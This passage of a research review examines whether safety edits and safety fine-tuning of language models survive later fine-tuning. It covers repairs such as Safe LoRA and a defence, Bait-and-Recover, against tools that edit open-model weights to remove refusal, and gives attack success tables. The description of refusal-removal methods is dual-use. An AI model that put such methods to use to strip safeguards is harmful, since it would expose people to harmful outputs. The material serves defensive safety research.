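Safety edits may still last longer than factual ones. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the edits that survived tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while the lost ones involved rarer words. A refusal is a common answer in any chat model and can take many forms, whereas a factual edit needs one particular name. In the ROSI appendix, Llama-2-7B-chat kept nearly all its refusals of plain harmful requests after LoRA training if it had been edited first, but lost many if it had not. This is direct evidence that a safety edit can survive later training,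 but the test covered only one model and no jailbreaks.

### Whether safety fine-tuning survives later training

Later training can undo the effect of extra safety fine-tuning just as easily. Before their harmless fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues gave some copies of each model further safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples, which reduced attack success to zero. The table shows the results of then training these copies on Alpaca.

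| | Llama-3.1-8B as released | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples | Qwen2.5-7B as released | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Alpaca | 6.2% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% | 9.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

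In eight of the twelve comparisons after Alpaca training, the model with extra safety training was less safe than the released version. A perfect score before deployment is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave after its next round of training. These results also don't show that edits last longer than safety fine-tuning, because the ROSI experiment used a different model, training data and requests. A fair test would put both kinds of protection through the same later training.

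### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

One remedy is a little more safety training. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero with 10 safety examples when the model had been trained on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 when it had been trained on 5,000. Most scores on the general tests changed little, but one Llama version lost 10.6 points on yes-or-no reading questions. All these tests have fixed answer options, so they might not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

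A developer can also repair the weights directly. The best-known method of this kind is Safe LoRA, the SafeLoRA of the ROSI experiment. It compares the safety-trained chat model with its base version and uses the difference between their weights to define a safe subspace, a set of directions in which changes should do little harm to refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes the rule for the repair. If $\Delta W$ is the change that LoRA made to a matrix, and $P$ projects it onto the safe subspace, then

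$$\Delta W' = \begin{cases} P\,\Delta W & \text{if } \cos(\Delta W,\, P\,\Delta W) < \tau\\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method replaces an update with its projection onto the safe directions when the cosine between the two is below the threshold $\tau$. Suppose the update is $(3, 4)$ and only the first direction is safe. The projected update is $(3, 0)$, and the cosine is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would discard the 4, including any part of the new skill that depended on it. A threshold below 0.6 would keep both the new skill and the damage to refusal.

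The subspace also reflects more than safety, because a chat model differs from its base version in how it follows instructions too. In the ROSI experiment, SafeLoRA preserved more of Llama-2's refusals than ordinary LoRA did, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure its effect on capability. The two approaches can be combined, as in SafeLoRA, where fine-tuning teaches the model the new task and a formula then corrects the weights.

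Checking only the start of training would not be enough. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), updates for an unrelated task may at first avoid the directions that matter to safety, but the curvature of the training loss gradually bends them back. If the drift into those directions after time $t$ is about $\gamma t^2$, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, then

$$\text{damage} \propto \lambda(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

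where $\lambda$ measures how sensitive safety is to the drift. On this approximation, which applies early in training, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. A repair such as Safe LoRA avoids part of the problem by working on the total change once training has finished. *RefusalGuard* instead preserves the structure behind refusal while the model trains, and it kept competitive GSM8K scores.

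### Protection when other people hold the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove either kind of protection. *Bait-and-Recover* (September 2026) introduces a defence against automated tools that edit the weights of open models to remove refusal. These tools rely on measurements of the model's activations, which the defence makes misleading.

It adds small low-rank matrices to pairs of neighbouring layers. The "bait" in the first layer blurs the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the "recovery" matrices in the second return the residual stream to nearly its original state. Let $h$ be the original model's stream after the second layer of a pair, and $\tilde h$ the defended model's. The recovery matrices train to reduce the relative error

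$$\frac{\lVert \tilde h - h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

averaged over prompts and layer pairs. This loss updates only the recovery matrices, because otherwise training could reduce it by erasing the bait. The developer finally merges everything into the weights. Under the definitions used here this is fine-tuning, since gradient descent trains added low-rank matrices, as it does for circuit breakers.

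In the tests, one removal tool made 200 attempts on each model. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the model still refused after the most damaging attempt that left its ordinary output largely unchanged (a KL divergence of at most 0.10). The last two columns show how much the defence changed general capability, in percentage points. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

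| | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, with defence | Change in MMLU-Redux | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46 | 78 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 60 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5 | 67 | +0.1 | −3.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 82 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The defence raised the average from 16.25 to 71.75 refusals, with little harm except to the smallest model's ability to follow instructions. When the limit on changes to ordinary output was ten times looser, the defended models still averaged 54 refusals, compared with fewer than 4 without the defence. But with a limit of 0.05, the tool left the defended Qwen3-4B with fewer refusals than the undefended version, 78 compared with 97.

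The tool measured activations in its default way, so a version adapted to the defence might do much better. *Bait-and-Recover* does not claim to protect against further fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it does not compare its defence with others. The bait could also interfere with legitimate repairs. ROSI, for instance, depends on a clear difference between harmful and harmless activations, so a developer who applied it to a defended model might strengthen the wrong direction.
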